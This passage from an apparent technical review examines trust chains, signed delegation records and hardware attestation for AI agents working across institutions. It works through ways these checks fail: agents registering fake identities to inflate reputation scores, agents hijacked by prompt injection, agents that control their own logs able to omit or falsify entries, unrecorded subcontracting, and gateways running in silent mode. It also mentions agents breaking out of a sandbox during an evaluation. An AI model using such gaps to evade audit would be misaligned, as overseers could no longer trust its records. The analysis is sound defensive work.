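If the fifty-member federation uses mutual pinning, adding a fifty-first member requires a hundred new pinned keys, because the newcomer pins fifty and each existing member pins one. Somebody also has to decide whether the newcomer is trustworthy, which is harder than pinning the keys.

A new laboratory may have a better agent than any established laboratory, but it has no record, so each hospital may prefer to wait until another has tried it. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for payments between agents in open markets, addresses this problem with parties called TrustRoots. A new provider can obtain its first link of trust through a TrustRoot, and a new buyer can make a first payment without already having such a link. The price of starting serves as an entry fee, so someone who invents a hundred agents can't get this first allowance for all of them free. A TrustRoot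 is an introducer, however, so this solution to direct trust's problem with newcomers relies on a small amount of transitive trust.

An institution that relies on direct trust is also slow to notice problems. Suppose an agent misreads one count in 500, and each of fifty hospitals sends it 100 counts a month. One hospital will see an error about every five months, and might well attribute it to chance. Together the hospitals will see about ten a month, but they can use that evidence only if they report errors to a common party and act on what it tells them, which again means relying on someone else's word.

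In an intermediate arrangement, each institution vouches only for its own agents. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, simulated eight organisations that work this way. Each runs its own certificate authority, with no shared root above them. The receiving organisation rejects any certificate that wasn't signed by the named organisation's own authority. So the laboratory could vouch for all its own agents but not for the centre's. The hospital then doesn't have to assess each agent's identity separately, but it still has to decide which organisations to admit.

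### What goes wrong along a chain

Transitive trust saves much of that work, but introduces failures of its own.

A chain of delegations can end up granting more access than the first grant allowed. This can happen in the prototype described in *NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026), which handles identity, delegation, trust and payment without a central authority. In its delegations, an empty list of resources means "no restriction". This is convenient for the person who makes the first grant, but the software compares each grant only with the one directly above it. Suppose the hospital restricts the laboratory to blood counts. The laboratory can still delegate to an intermediary with an empty list, and the intermediary can then grant the centre access to genetic tests, because the grant directly above has no restriction. Larsen and Moghaddam disclose the problem and advise setting a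 restriction at every hop. The prototype's capability lists don't have this problem, because the software rejects empty ones.

An institution can depend on a single introducer without realising it. The hospital may use five laboratories accredited by five different bodies, but if it accepted all five bodies on the word of the same foreign regulator, one bad judgement by that regulator could affect every laboratory. Like a faulty test, the regulator is a shared cause of error, but it is harder to spot because its name may not appear in any attestation the hospital receives.

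News of a withdrawal has to pass along the whole chain, and each link can delay it. If the centre's accreditor updates its list daily, the laboratory fetches that list daily and the hospital fetches the laboratory's list daily, the hospital may learn of a withdrawal nearly three days late. In Larsen and Moghaddam's tests, a revocation reached all three relays (servers that store and forward messages) in a median of 337 milliseconds, but those relays ran in a local test setup. Relays don't synchronise with each other, so a verifier that queries a relay that the revocation never reached will see the old permission. After a planned key change, signatures made with the old key also remain valid for an hour by default, so a thief who has that key can still use it during that time.

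An introducer, or someone who has deceived one, can create agents solely to vouch for another agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which a single agent registers many identities and uses them to build its own reputation. The reputation system counts the endorsements but can't detect that they all come from the same source.

### Microsoft's rule for chains

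ADR 0008, the Microsoft proposal for reconciling two institutions' policies, also has a rule for chains of three or more institutions. By default, trust is not transitive. If the hospital has an agreement with the laboratory and the laboratory has one with the centre, the hospital does not have to trust the centre. Microsoft chose this default because "transitive trust in identity systems is where security models fail."

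The rule allows exceptions for large consortia and for chains of agents that share a task, under these conditions:

- The institutions at both ends, here the hospital and the centre, must agree to the relationship. The laboratory can introduce them but can't authorise it.
- The chain may have at most two hops. From the hospital to the laboratory is one and from the laboratory to the centre is another, which leaves room for only one introducer.
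- The least privileged level anywhere on the path applies to the whole path.

The tier numbers are confusing because a higher number means less privilege. In Microsoft's example, X trusts Y at tier 2 and Y trusts Z at tier 3, so X treats Z as tier 3. Microsoft calls this "the minimum of the chain", meaning the lowest privilege. A programmer who took the smaller number would put Z at tier 2 and give it more access than the rule permits.

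Requiring consent from both sides almost fully answers Christianson and Harbison's objection. The laboratory can't add the centre to the hospital's list on its own, and it can't hide the centre's identity, because the hospital has to agree to a named party. The sample record for such a relationship also has introductions turned off and a permitted depth of zero by default.

However, the record has no field for subject matter. It contains the two institutions, a tier, the introduction setting and the depth. The hospital might reasonably put the laboratory at tier 2 for blood counts and at no tier for genetic tests, but it would have to say so elsewhere, for instance in the statement of permitted purposes sent with each request. The tier also doesn't show whether the laboratory is a good judge of specialist centres. Microsoft concedes that, without the exceptions, separate agreements at every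 hop don't scale to large open systems, and it leaves the detailed rules for longer chains to a later document.

### A score that an introducer can inflate

Larsen and Moghaddam let trust pass more freely and discount it by distance. An agent can publish a signed statement that another agent has a certain capability, with a confidence between 0 and 1. To decide whether to trust a stranger, the software finds the paths of such statements that lead to it and combines them:

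trust = 1 − ∏ (1 − *d*ⁿ × *w*₁ × *w*₂ × … × *w*ₙ)

Here *n* is the number of statements on a path, the *w*s are their confidence values, and *d* is a discount for each step, 0.5 by default. The software multiplies the brackets for all the paths together (∏), ignoring paths that have more than four steps or whose own value is below 0.01.

If the hospital itself vouches for an agent at 0.9, the only path has one step, and the score is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. No agent can score above 0.5 on a single path.

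Now suppose the hospital gives an introducer a confidence of 0.9, and the introducer turns out to be dishonest. It invents ten agents, vouches for each at 1.0, and has each vouch for a bad agent at 1.0. That makes ten paths with three steps each:

0.5³ × 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.1125

1 − (1 − 0.1125)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.8875¹⁰ ≈ 0.70

A hospital with a threshold of 0.5 would accept this agent and reject the one the hospital itself had vouched for. Six invented agents would be enough to pass that threshold.

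The formula treats each path as independent evidence, but all ten begin with the hospital's trust in one introducer. If the introducer is lying, every path is worthless. Counting that shared step once gives a very different answer. The step is worth 0.45, and each remaining pair of steps is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the total is:

0.45 × (1 − (1 − 0.25)¹⁰) ≈ 0.42

However many agents the introducer invents, this corrected score stays below 0.45.

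| What the introducer does | Score under the formula | With the shared step counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Vouches for the bad agent directly | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Vouches through ten invented agents | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Also has the ten vouch for one another | 0.998 | Below 0.45 |

The last row follows from the same definition. Ten agents that all vouch for each other create ninety more paths. Each path has four steps, which is within the length limit, and a value of about 0.056, which is well above the cut-off. The introducer gives up nothing extra for these paths.

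Under this definition, the score also depends on which trust roots the operator chooses, because the software starts its search from them. If the hospital had listed the dishonest introducer as a root and the software counted steps from there, each path would have only two steps, and ten invented agents would score 0.94.

Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge the shared-path problem. They note that it always raises the score, and that the overestimate is at most 1/16 for two paths with two steps each, one of them shared. This bound is correct. With every confidence at 1, the formula gives 0.4375, and counting the shared step once gives 0.375, a difference of exactly 1/16. But the bound covers only one pair of short paths. For the ten invented agents, the overestimate is about 0.27, more than four times as much, and it approaches 0.55 as the introducer adds more. Larsen and Moghaddam haven't measured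 the size of the error in realistic networks.

Larsen and Moghaddam's other defence is to charge 1,000 satoshis for each identity. A satoshi is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin, so if a bitcoin sold for $100,000, the ten invented agents would cost $10. In their simulations, five fake identities reached a score of 0.48 for 5,000 satoshis, and twenty reached 0.998. They say the scheme deters fake identities through cost but isn't formally resistant to them. That is a fair description, but the deterrent looks very weak where a false score could win a laboratory contract. The trust calculation also doesn't include whether an identity has paid, so the charge matters only if something else stops unpaid identities from vouching.

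A better fix would be to limit how much any one introducer can add to the hospital's confidence in that introducer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends linking every agent to a verified person or organisation that answers for it. The software could then trace all ten invented agents to one owner and count them once. Someone has to verify the owners, and the hospital has to accept the verifier's key.

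### Composing attestations over several hops

So far the chain has carried permissions and opinions, but servers' signed reports about their own software raise a further difficulty. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) surveyed the use of protected hardware for AI agents in *When Agents Handle Secrets* and found that current methods mostly let one verifier check one machine. In a chain, the hospital might have verified the laboratory's server, and the laboratory might have verified the centre's, but the hospital still wouldn't know whether to rely on the centre.

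The answer depends on what the laboratory's software does. If an auditor has confirmed that this software sends counts only to servers running approved versions, the hospital learns something about the centre from the laboratory's report. If the software only logs the centre's version and sends the count anyway, the hospital learns almost nothing about the centre. According to Forough and colleagues, the things that matter are the content of the claims, the delegation model and any authority the intermediary has to attest again.

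According to the May 2026 survey, nobody had proposed a complete method for composing attestations along such a chain. The method would have to cover together whether each machine runs the right software, where each result came from, how recent the evidence is, whether anyone has revoked it, and what each party may do. It would also have to be quick to check. Several designs have appeared since the survey.

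Some take on the privacy of what passes along the chain. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) proposes attaching proofs that data meets a condition without revealing the data. If every hop demands its own proof, the record shows what happened at each boundary, but each hop adds delay. Others supply parts of the survey's list:

| Requirement | Later design | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
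| The right software | Nguyen and Husain | Model, tools and system prompt, where a request first enters the federation |
| Origin of results | *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* | Which institution released an output, and whether the handovers between institutions had approval |
| Recent evidence and revocation | *AgentCap*; *Subjects, Not Authors* | Revocation at every hop; rights worked out from the current agreement when a request arrives |
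| Limits on authority | *InterSAGE* | Permissions that only narrow |
| Quick checking | Larsen and Moghaddam | About 0.06 milliseconds for a four-hop delegation chain |

Nguyen and Husain come closest to a full combination. Their design joins agent identity, trust across organisations, checks on the model and prompt, permission checks on each tool call and a tamper-evident record, and they report finding no earlier design that did so. But in their simulation the software check runs only once, when the request enters the federation, and not on agents the request reaches later. If the hospital's request entered at the laboratory, the specialist centre's agent would not undergo this check. It could be running a different model from the approved one, and the hospital would still receive its reading of a suspected leukaemia.

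*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review from September 2026, finds that early proposals agree on the general approach, which is to preserve the chain, narrow the scope at each hop, tie authority to a task and keep evidence for an audit. It describes this as a design intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus, so the survey's statement still seems right. Until a complete method exists, the hospital can ask for the centre's own attestations, forwarded unaltered, and check them against attesters it has accepted itself. It would then be relying on direct trust again, with the drawbacks that brings.

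## How can each step of delegated work be traced to someone who authorised it?

Suppose the hospital starts treating a patient for leukaemia and then discovers that the report was wrong. The hospital had sent the count to the laboratory, whose agent passed it to the specialist centre, and the report came back through the laboratory. The laboratory blames the centre for misreading the count. The centre replies that it reported a viral infection, not leukaemia.

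To trace each step, the hospital needs a delegation path, the record of which agent passed a task to which, from the first request to the last output. The attestation chains described so far show only why the hospital accepted the centre's key or its competence, and they would look the same if the centre had never seen the blood count. Delegation paths and attestation chains can also run through different institutions. The laboratory that handles the count is on the delegation path even though it vouches for nobody, while a national authority may be involved only because it vouches for the centre's key.

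*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without records that connect the request to the handovers and the purchase, the traveller can't tell whose agent was at fault.

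Liu and Yu, in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, reduce the investigation to asking which institution released these exact bytes and whether the institution that supposedly handed over the task approved that particular handover. A permission issued last week is not enough to settle either question, because the report did not exist yet.

### Signing each output

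In Liu and Yu's design, each institution signs what its agents release, using the runtime, the program that hosts the agents and delivers their output. When the centre's agent finishes a reading, the runtime computes a hash of the output's exact bytes and puts it in a record. The record also contains the centre's name, the agent's identifier, creation and expiry times, a random number, a reference to the previous step's record, and a count of the steps so far. The runtime then signs the whole record.

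The agent never holds the signing key or fills in any of these fields. If it held the key, an agent hijacked by text it processes (an attack called prompt injection) could sign a false account of its own work. Without the key, a hijacked agent can still produce a harmful reading, but the runtime will record that reading as the centre's.

To settle the dispute, the hospital hashes the report it received and compares the result with the hash in the centre's record. If they match, the report already contained the word "leukaemia" when the centre released it. If they differ, and the record is otherwise valid, someone changed the report after it left the centre. This check works only if the hospital kept the exact bytes, since a copy pasted into a patient file may have lost a line break, which would change the hash.

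If an attacker controls the runtime, the record may no longer reflect what the agent produced. Liu and Yu also let an institution label a record as covering a session, a turn or a single tool call, but their prototype has no sequence numbers, so it can't prove that someone has reordered two outputs within a session. This would matter if the centre sent a provisional reading and then a final one.

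### Three ways to record a handover

Answering the second question requires evidence that connects the records of different institutions. Liu and Yu compare three constructions. They call the step that hands over a task the parent and the step that receives it the child. Here, the laboratory is the parent and the centre is the child.

In a signed linked list, each record contains the hash of the one before it:

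previous hash = SHA-256(parent's record)

The centre's runtime includes a hash of the laboratory's record in its own record and signs the result. If anyone later changes the laboratory's record or removes it from the middle of the path, the hash will no longer match the record before the centre's. Signing each record separately wouldn't reveal a removal, because the remaining signatures would still verify.

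The Merkle variant replaces that hash with one that covers every record so far. Software hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. A short proof can then show that one record belongs to a long path, using about ten hashes for a path of 1,000 records. But an investigator who wants the whole path has to read every record anyway, so the variant adds little here.

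In the co-signed graph, both institutions sign each handover between them. They sign the same text:

handover text = standard form of (purpose label, SHA-256(parent's record), child's record without its signatures)

The centre then signs its completed record as well. A handover between two agents of the same institution needs only that institution's signature.

The child's record contains the hash of the output, so the laboratory can't sign the handover until the centre has finished the reading. In Liu and Yu's live test, the parent also signed after the child's model had written its answer. The second signature therefore confirms a handover after the fact, and permission to start requires a separate attestation of authority. If the laboratory refuses to sign or is offline, the centre can't complete the record and the handover fails, but by then the centre has seen the patient's count.

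### What a stolen key can do

A thief who has the centre's key wants to make it look as if the laboratory ordered a genetic test. Under the linked list, the thief could do this in four steps:

1. Obtain a copy of a genuine record from the laboratory.
2. Compute its hash.
3. Write a record in which the centre carries out the test on the laboratory's instructions, and include the hash.
4. Sign the record with the centre's stolen key.

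Every check passes, although the laboratory has never seen the new record. The Merkle variant fails in the same way, because the thief can recompute the combined hash. The co-signed graph rejects the record because it lacks the laboratory's signature over that exact text. The thief always succeeds under the other two constructions, but Liu and Yu prove that the chance of success is negligible under the co-signed graph if the signature and hash methods are sound.

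| Stolen key | What the thief tries | Linked list and Merkle variant | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| The centre's | Claim that the laboratory ordered a task | Accepted | Rejected |
| The laboratory's | Rewrite its own record after the centre has referred to it | Rejected | Rejected |
| Any one institution's | Rewrite a run of steps inside that institution at the end of the path | Accepted | Accepted |
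| Both | Invent a handover between the two | Accepted | Accepted |

The last row also covers collusion. If the laboratory and the centre agree on a false account, both can sign it, and nothing in the path will show that it is false.

The co-signed graph protects the laboratory only if the laboratory's signing software refuses requests for tasks the laboratory never delegated. If the software signs every request, the thief can get the missing signature by asking for it. The software should check each request against the laboratory's own list of delegated tasks.

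Liu and Yu also assume that each verifier has an accurate list of institutions and their keys. If attackers can enrol themselves, as they can in an open registry, a verifier can't use the checks to distinguish them from genuine institutions. A thief could then add an invented laboratory to the hospital's list instead of stealing the real laboratory's key.

### What the tests measured

Liu and Yu first tested whether their software catches altered paths. They inserted false records, removed records from the middle, moved records between paths and revised earlier records after later ones existed. They also gave a parent more children than its signed limit allowed. They ran each attack 1,000 times on each construction, then repeated the first four attacks in a second round with the complete set of checks. The software rejected all 27,000 attempts. As Liu and Yu point out, this shows that the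 program follows its own rules, but it doesn't measure how well the design would withstand new kinds of attack.

They also measured speed:

| Test | Set-up | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Path checks alone | One laptop, five-step paths, 1,000 trials | Per step: linked list 24.3 microseconds, Merkle variant 72.7, co-signed graph 499.2 |
| Live tasks | Three programs on one laptop, 30 tasks per condition | No evidence 770.8 ms, linked list 826.2 ms, co-signed graph 813.1 ms |
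| Cloud | Three servers on Amazon's AWS, 1,000 co-signed paths | 3.651 ms to issue the evidence, 5.015 ms to verify it |

The co-signed graph takes about twenty times as long to check as the linked list, but still only half a millisecond per step. These figures exclude the time to check each record's main signature.

In the live test, a parent agent read a child agent's Agent Card and sent it a task over A2A. The child fetched information from a tool, and a small language model on the laptop wrote the answer. All 30 co-signed tasks passed verification. Liu and Yu also tested a forged record signed with only the child's key, which the linked list accepted and the co-signed graph rejected.

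Co-signed tasks took an average of 42.3 ms (5.5 per cent) longer than tasks without evidence. Creating and verifying the evidence took only 28.3 ms of that, and ordinary variation between runs could explain much of the rest. The linked list was slower than the co-signed graph despite requiring less work, so the total times are imprecise. Thirty tasks are enough to show that the evidence adds little time compared with the model's answer, which took 681.3 ms on average, but too few to rank the constructions by total time.

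On AWS, all 1,000 valid paths passed. The software also rejected a replayed record, an unregistered parent and a revoked child key, and it issued no evidence when the parent refused to sign. The timings leave out the language model, network encryption and a service for storing keys securely. Two real institutions would need the encryption and probably the key storage service. The test servers belonged to one cloud provider, and sending a message between distant cities could take longer than issuing and verifying the evidence combined.

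A few more milliseconds don't matter for a blood count that waits an hour for a doctor. Keeping the laboratory's signing service available whenever the centre finishes a reading, day or night, is probably a greater burden. The institutions would also have to agree on a standard form, since the prototype doesn't fully follow RFC 8785.

### Linking two institutions' records by hash

Microsoft's ADR 0008, the proposal for reconciling two institutions' policies, avoids the joint signature. Each institution signs its own account of the exchange, and hashes connect the accounts. When the hospital sends a count to the laboratory:

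1. The hospital's agent creates a trace number and includes it in the request.
2. The hospital signs a record of the outgoing request.
3. The laboratory computes a hash of the request it received and uses this to match the records, so it doesn't have to rely on the hospital's trace number.
4. The laboratory signs its own record, which includes the hash of the hospital's record.

Both records contain the trace number, which helps staff search their logs. If the trace number and the hash point to different requests, the auditor has a discrepancy to investigate.

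The hash proves that the laboratory's record came later, because the laboratory couldn't have computed it before the hospital's text existed. Anyone who has both records can confirm this without accepting the hospital's key. The signatures show who wrote each record. Microsoft keeps proof of order separate from proof of authorship because an auditor may trust only one of the signers. It argues that a reference to the other institution's signature would make the proof of order depend on trust in that signer.

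The hash proves only the order of the two records. The laboratory may have written its record a second or a month after the hospital's, and the times in both records are the institutions' own statements. The hash also doesn't show that the hospital sent its request to this laboratory, since anyone with a copy of the hospital's record can hash it. The linked list has the same weakness.

The hospital's own signed record could close this gap if it named the laboratory and identified the request. It would show that the hospital consented before the work began, and the hospital wouldn't have to be online when the laboratory finished. The format in the proposal lists no field for the recipient or the requested action, so the institutions would have to add both.

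No institution owns the combined history. An auditor would start with the laboratory's record, read the hash in it and ask the hospital for the matching record. The auditor would then hash that record, compare the two values and verify each signature separately. Microsoft describes the trail in the other direction, from the caller's record to the callee's. That would require the hospital to make another record after the reply, because two records can't each contain the other's hash.

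The institutions may also publish the hash of each record in a public log, with the time and the signer. The log shows that the record existed by that time, so the laboratory can't replace it unnoticed. The patient's details stay private because the record itself isn't published. But if the hospital loses its copy, the auditor can only confirm that a record existed, not read it. Microsoft lists the software for linking records as follow-up work.

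### Recording the conversation

These records identify the handover but contain little about how the agents arrived at the result. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for recording the whole exchange. It is an IETF draft, not a standard, dated February 2026 and revised in August.

A record lists messages, tool calls and their results, and events such as permission changes. It can also include the model's written reasoning, although the draft warns that this may differ from the reasoning that produced the action. An identifier can link each tool call to its result, so an investigator could check whether the centre's agent fetched the right patient's count before it answered.

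The format puts a short summary outside the signed part of the record, with the session number, the vendor, and the start and end times. Software can use this summary to sort records without opening them, but the signature doesn't protect it, so a verifier should take these details from the signed part.

Birkholz and colleagues warn that nobody can detect changes made to a recording before the software signs it. The software may sign when the conversation ends or at set points during it, and signing more often leaves less time for tampering. An agent that controls its own recording "can omit or falsify entries". The format therefore has a field that names the program that made the recording, as distinct from the agent that held the conversation. The field is optional, but the hospital would be wise to require it.

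Kühlewind and Birkholz would make these conversation records part of a larger audit trail. Their architecture has separate records for actions, delegations, permission changes, and the user's requests and approvals. Each participant records its own part, and an auditor connects a delegation to the request that led to it. The work is at an early stage. The IETF declined a request for a session on the subject in July 2026, according to *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), though a revised draft of the architecture followed in September.

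### When a record is missing

The effect of omitting a record depends on its place in the path. If someone withholds the laboratory's record, the centre's record still contains the hash of the missing record and a count of two earlier steps. The hospital can see that a record is missing and should reject the path as incomplete.

Nothing in the records reveals a missing step at the end of a path. Suppose the centre sends the count to a cheap subcontractor without recording it, then releases the subcontractor's reading as its own. No earlier record refers to the missing step, and the step count covers only what came before. Every signature and hash remains valid, and the centre's output record is accurate because the centre did release those bytes.

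Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, distinguishes integrity (nobody has altered the existing records) from completeness (every event has a record). In an invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao narrows this to a claim that an auditor can check: before the agent sent each email with an attachment in March, a signed-in person approved a permission naming the recipient and the attachment's hash.

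The evidence is in logs kept separately by the agent, the server that issues permissions, and the gateway that delivers the mail. For one email, the agent logged a confirmation in its chat window and the gateway logged the delivery, but the server's log has no matching permission. If that log is complete, this email alone disproves the claim that every email was authorised. For another email, the firm has lost the server's log for the relevant hour, so the auditor can't tell whether anyone authorised it.

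The gateway's log helps because the agent doesn't write it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) extends this idea to any service an agent calls. The service signs a receipt for the call, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. Neither the agent nor the institution that runs it can alter the receipt. The hospital could then search the public log for receipts instead of relying on the centre's account.

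But an agent that calls no service leaves no receipt, and a dishonest service can collude with the agent. Figuera concedes that services currently have no reason to take part. Receipts can also miss a secret subcontractor, because a service learns whose key to use from the permission that accompanies the call. If the centre sends the count under its own permission, the receipt goes to the centre, and the hospital finds nothing in the log.

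Kühlewind and Birkholz likewise say that their architecture doesn't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who collude in every role. To find the subcontractor, the hospital would need evidence from outside the agents' records, such as the invoices the centre paid.

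## Can an attestation show what an agent is running, and which attacks does that stop?

Suppose the path is complete and the specialist centre's agent did produce the leukaemia report. The centre could still have switched that agent to a cheaper model the night before. The agent would have the same name, key and certificate as when the accreditation body tested it, so all the earlier checks on keys, certificates and signed outputs would pass. The hospital also needs to know what the agent was running when it read the count.

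### Measure, sign, compare, report

The method for finding this out is remote attestation, in which a machine reports on its own software. For the centre's server, it could go like this:

1. Measure. Before the agent starts, a component that the agent can't alter computes hashes of the agent's software and settings.
2. Sign. The hospital sends a fresh random number. The server's processor signs the hashes together with this number, using a private key that the server's software can't read.
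3. Compare. The hospital, or a checking service it has chosen, verifies the signature with the help of the chip maker's public key and looks for the random number. It then compares each hash with a list of approved values.
4. Report. If a service made the comparison, it signs the result and sends it to the hospital, whose composition policy treats it as one more attestation.

The random number prevents the centre from sending an old report after changing the software. The approved values could come from the auditor, whose attestation would list the hashes of the configuration it examined.

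A mismatch can have a harmless cause. If the centre corrects a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions, the hash changes, and the hospital's software refuses the agent until someone approves the new version. An institution that updates its agents every week would need a new approval each time.

### What there is to measure

An agent's behaviour depends on its model, its tools, its standing instructions and the machine it runs on, and some of these are easier to measure than others.

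The model is a large file of numbers, called weights. If the centre has the file, its software can hash it. But many institutions use a model that another company runs as an online service. They never receive the weights, so they can record only the name and version the company gives them. If the company changes the model behind that name, their record stays the same.

The centre can hash the code of tools on its own server, but not of tools on someone else's. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* points out that under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way of connecting agents to tools, the agent's side simply reads the list of tools that the server declares.

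The system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, is short and easy to hash. If the software inserts details such as the date or the patient's age, it has to hash only the fixed part, because otherwise the hash would change whenever those details did.

What an agent is running includes the machine's firmware, its operating system and the program that hosts the agent. Someone can tamper with these after the agent starts, and a hash taken at the start won't show it. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public review, therefore treats the identity of the installed application and its behaviour while running as separate layers of evidence.

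None of these measurements covers what the agent reads during its work, such as the text of a referral letter.

### Who controls the machine

On an ordinary server, the administrator can change the program that computes the hashes. The centre's administrator could load the cheaper model and have the program send the approved hash anyway. If the signing key is also on that server, the signature will be valid.

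*Hardware-attested MCP runtime* (2026), an early description of a program that checks agents' tool calls, lists three ways this can go wrong:

- An administrator replaces the approved rules, and the program that should notice runs under an operating system the administrator controls.
- Malicious code inside the checking program turns a refusal into an approval.
- Anyone with the signing key writes a new log that passes every check.

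Protected hardware makes all three harder. A processor with a trusted execution environment encrypts a program's memory and blocks the operating system and its administrator from accessing it. The chip measures the software it loads there and signs the measurement. Siddique (2026) explains in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* that anyone can check that signature against the chip maker's published keys. The administrator can still load different software, but that changes the measurement.

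The products differ in how much they protect. According to Forough and colleagues, Intel's SGX covers selected parts of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP cover a whole virtual machine. A virtual machine can hold a complete agent, but it also contains more software that must be free of faults. Large models usually run on graphics processors, and these Intel and AMD products can't protect data in a graphics processor's memory, but NVIDIA's H100 can. Forough and colleagues also warn that protecting one component doesn't protect the rest, so a model may run in protected memory while the agent's stored notes and tool connections are outside it.

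This protection assumes that the attacker is remote, or is an administrator without physical access to the hardware. Siddique reports that an attack called TEE.fail extracted signing keys from fully updated SEV-SNP and TDX systems, using a device on the memory connection that cost less than $1,000. With such a key, an attacker could sign false reports about which software is running.

If the centre owns its server, the party with physical access is also the party whose honesty the hospital wants to check. A report from a cloud provider's server is better evidence against misconduct by the centre's staff, because they can't open the machine, but the hospital then has to trust the provider's staff. In both cases, the hospital also has to trust the chip maker.

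### TRACE

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a common format for such evidence about AI agents. OPAQUE, which sells protected-computing products, developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and introduced it in June 2026. On 25 August the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it would take over governance of the specification.

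A TRACE record is one signed text that draws on several existing standards. The table adapts the sample record in AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1* (2026), the project's own summary, to the centre's agent.

| Part of the record | Content | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The agent's name in the centre's system | Whether the hospital accepts whoever issued the name |
| Model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the weights | How well the model reads blood counts |
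| Runtime | The type of protected hardware and its measurement | Flaws in the hardware or in the measured software |
| Policy | A hash of the rules, their version and whether the software enforces them | Whether they are the right rules |
| Data class | A label such as "confidential" | Whether someone chose the right label |
| Tool calls | How many there were, and a hash of the list | Calls the agent made by another route |
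| Build | Which system built the software, and a hash of the result | Mistakes in the original code |
| Appraisal | A checking service's verdict and the policy it applied | Whether the hospital would have applied that policy |

The record also contains a public key and the address of an entry in a public log. Because one signature covers the whole record, the centre can't attach a good hardware report from one machine to a list of tool calls from another.

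AgenTrust describes each field as independently verifiable. To check a hash, the hospital also needs an approved value to compare it with. The sample record includes a hash of the weights of one of Anthropic's Claude models. Ordinary customers use Claude as a service and don't have the weights, so the centre would have to get that hash from Anthropic or another company that has the weights.

#### What the software records today

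The format has room for more than the available software can prove. AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026) describes the program that implements TRACE. It is a gateway between an agent and its tools:

1. When it starts, the gateway measures its own code, its rules and its settings, and the hardware includes the result in a signed report.
2. The agent sends each tool call to the gateway, which allows it, blocks it or removes part of it.
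3. The gateway adds the call and the decision to a log in which each entry contains the hash of the one before.
4. At the end of the session, the gateway signs a TRACE record with a key that never leaves the protected memory.

Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, writes that these records currently cover which tools the agent called, which rules were loaded and what decision they produced for each call. His list doesn't include the model. If the centre had switched to a cheaper model, the hospital might not learn that from a gateway's record, even though the format has a field for the model. AgenTrust lists support for NVIDIA's protected graphics processors as planned.

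The tool servers are also outside the protected memory. The gateway can show that the centre's agent queried the patient database three times, but not that the database returned the right results. The published list gives each tool's name, the class of data and the decision, which protects privacy but doesn't show which patient was involved.

The hospital would have to check the fields that show which mode the gateway is in and whether it runs on protected hardware. In "enforcing" mode the gateway blocks forbidden calls, in "advisory" mode it logs them and lets them through, and in "silent" mode it neither blocks nor logs them. All three modes can run with the same approved rules, so the hash of the rules doesn't distinguish them. The gateway can also run without protected hardware, for testing. It still signs its records, but no chip backs them up. In the version that *Hardware-attested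 MCP runtime* describes, automatic selection fell back to this software mode when it found no suitable hardware. The later version refuses to start without suitable hardware unless the operator has asked for software mode.

To test the program that checks these records, the developers ran it on two real hardware reports, one from an AMD machine in Microsoft's cloud and one from an Intel machine in Google's. Both checks succeeded, which is useful, but they are little evidence of how well the system would resist an attack. The gateway is still a developer preview.

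#### What a record says about conduct

OPAQUE made larger claims for TRACE when it announced the transfer. It referred to the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), OPAQUE correctly argued that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls stayed in force. Its chief executive also said that if TRACE were generally adopted, people could control what agents are allowed to do and "prove what they actually did."

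The last part is too strong, because a gateway records only the calls that pass through it, and an agent that has broken out of its sandbox may have other routes. For the blood count, a TRACE record could show that the agent called only permitted tools under the approved rules. The record would be the same whether the agent read the count correctly or mistook a viral infection for leukaemia. Siddique notes that a hardware report doesn't prove that the policy is the right one, and that it reduces the number of parties one must trust, but not to zero.

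OPAQUE also has a commercial interest. Siddique describes a model in which anyone can produce the evidence for free, while a business acts as the authority that vouches for it at scale. He concedes that this could again concentrate power, which an open format is meant to avoid, and that a format tends to drift towards the needs of its largest user. Governance by the Linux Foundation should reduce that risk, but the arrangements are not yet settled. The announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE later removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements.

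The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks. Automated systems often download the same package many times, so this figure doesn't show how many institutions use TRACE.

### Fourteen attacks on a simulated federation

In a November 2026 study, Nguyen and Husain tested how many attacks such checks would stop. Their Agent Trust Infrastructure lets each institution vouch only for its own agents.

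Their eight simulated organisations resemble universities. Each has agents for admissions, financial aid, student records and advising, and a fifth that deals with outsiders. Nguyen and Husain add four groups of checks, one after another:

- Identity: the sender must sign the request with its own key.
- Trust: the sender's certificate must come from its own organisation's authority, which must belong to the federation. The certificate must not have expired, and nobody may have revoked the sender or its organisation.
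- Configuration: the agent's model, tool and system prompt must match the approved versions.
- Policy: an agent may not change another organisation's records, process the same transaction twice or read more than one financial-aid record at a time.

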